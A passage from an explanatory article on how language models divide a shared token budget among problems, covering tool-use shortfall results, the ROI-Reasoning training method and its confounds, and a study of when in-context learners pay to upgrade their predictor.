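| GPT-5.5 without tools | 10% | 17% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | 16% | 23% | 39% |
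| Claude Opus 4.8 with tools | 3% | 11% | 4% |

The best division relies on hindsight, so a shortfall of 3% or 4% may mean that Claude Opus 4.8 had almost nothing left to gain. With tools, the agent sees how many actions remain, which may help it ration them. It also solved about five of the six problems at this budget, so it had little need to choose between them. At the tighter budget, its shortfall was 3% or less in mathematics and abstract reasoning, but 37% in programming.

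### Training on a shared budget

If every training problem has its own token limit, using too many tokens on one never lowers the score on another, so training doesn't reward a model for rationing them. To test whether a model can learn to ration, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on sets of three maths problems that shared a budget of 1,024 tokens. The model saw all three problems at once but had to answer them in the order given, without going back.

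Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated successful solutions that began with a prediction of their length (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more). If every sampled attempt at a problem had failed, the model was trained to predict that the problem wasn't worth attempting and then skip it. The second stage was reinforcement learning on whole papers, with generation stopping at 1,024 tokens. The model earned 1 point for each problem where both the answer and the length prediction were correct. The reward had no per-token penalty, because under the shared limit, tokens wasted on one problem already left fewer for the others.

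The table gives results for papers that put harder problems first. Scores are out of 3. The order loss is the share of its score that a model loses compared with when the same problems are arranged easiest first.

| Training | Score, 1,024 tokens | Order loss | Score, 512 tokens | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 32% | 0.15 | 73% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.15 | 4% | 0.51 | 50% |
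| Imitation stage only | 0.95 | 4% | 0.81 | 10% |
| Both stages | 1.12 | 2% | 0.93 | 14% |

At 1,024 tokens, reinforcement learning with a plain reward for correct answers did as well as the full method. At 512 tokens, a budget not used in reinforcement learning for either version, the plain-reward version did much worse than the full method. It seems to have learned a division that suits 1,024 tokens, much like an agent in the two-option example that stores its stopping points and can't adjust when the cost per sample changes. The full method also beat the original model on papers of four and five problems, which were not part of its training.

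### Training problems or networks?

The same network did better with different weights, so the original model's behaviour wasn't the best that network could produce. However, these results don't show that the improvement came from learning to ration.

Part of the gain came from solving problems better. With 4,096 tokens, where the three problems hardly compete for tokens, the trained model scored 1.13 on hard-first papers and the original model scored 0.64. This gain of 0.49 is about three quarters of the 0.63 gained at 1,024 tokens. The trained model may also have learned to write shorter solutions to every problem. If all three solutions fit in the budget, the order of the problems stops mattering, even if the model never weighs one problem against another.

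The problems also made rationing easier than usual because they came from three sources of very different difficulty: grade-school problems, harder school competition problems and the AIME. A small model can gain a lot by recognising AIME problems and skipping them, without estimating marginal gains. The problems came in a fixed order, so the model never had to choose which one to start with. In the main results every problem was worth one point, so those results don't show whether training would correct the neglect of point values that Fan and colleagues found.

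A more decisive experiment would train two copies of the network on the same problems, one with shared budgets and the other with a separate limit for each problem, and then test both on shared budgets. Varying the budget and the point values during training would reward the first copy for adjusting to them.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* provides indirect evidence that such training can work. A learner predicts a sequence of labels and can take a one-time penalty to use a more powerful predictor, which considers more kinds of rule. Upgrading is worthwhile only if the improvement over the remaining rounds exceeds the penalty, and the researchers can calculate the best decision exactly. They trained small networks on episodes with varied penalties and lengths, rewarding them only for the quality of their predictions minus any penalty taken. The networks learned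 to upgrade less often as the penalty per remaining round rose, much as the best policy does. The task was easier than dividing a budget among exam problems, because the researchers supplied both predictors and the networks only had to decide when to upgrade.

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested without this training, did poorly when they had to decide immediately. Even when the prompt stated how much the better predictor would gain per round, they largely ignored the price, though they did respond to the stated gain. Three models that could reason before deciding weighed the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in about the right proportions. When they had to work out the gain from the sequence instead, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and that model failed to estimate the gain.
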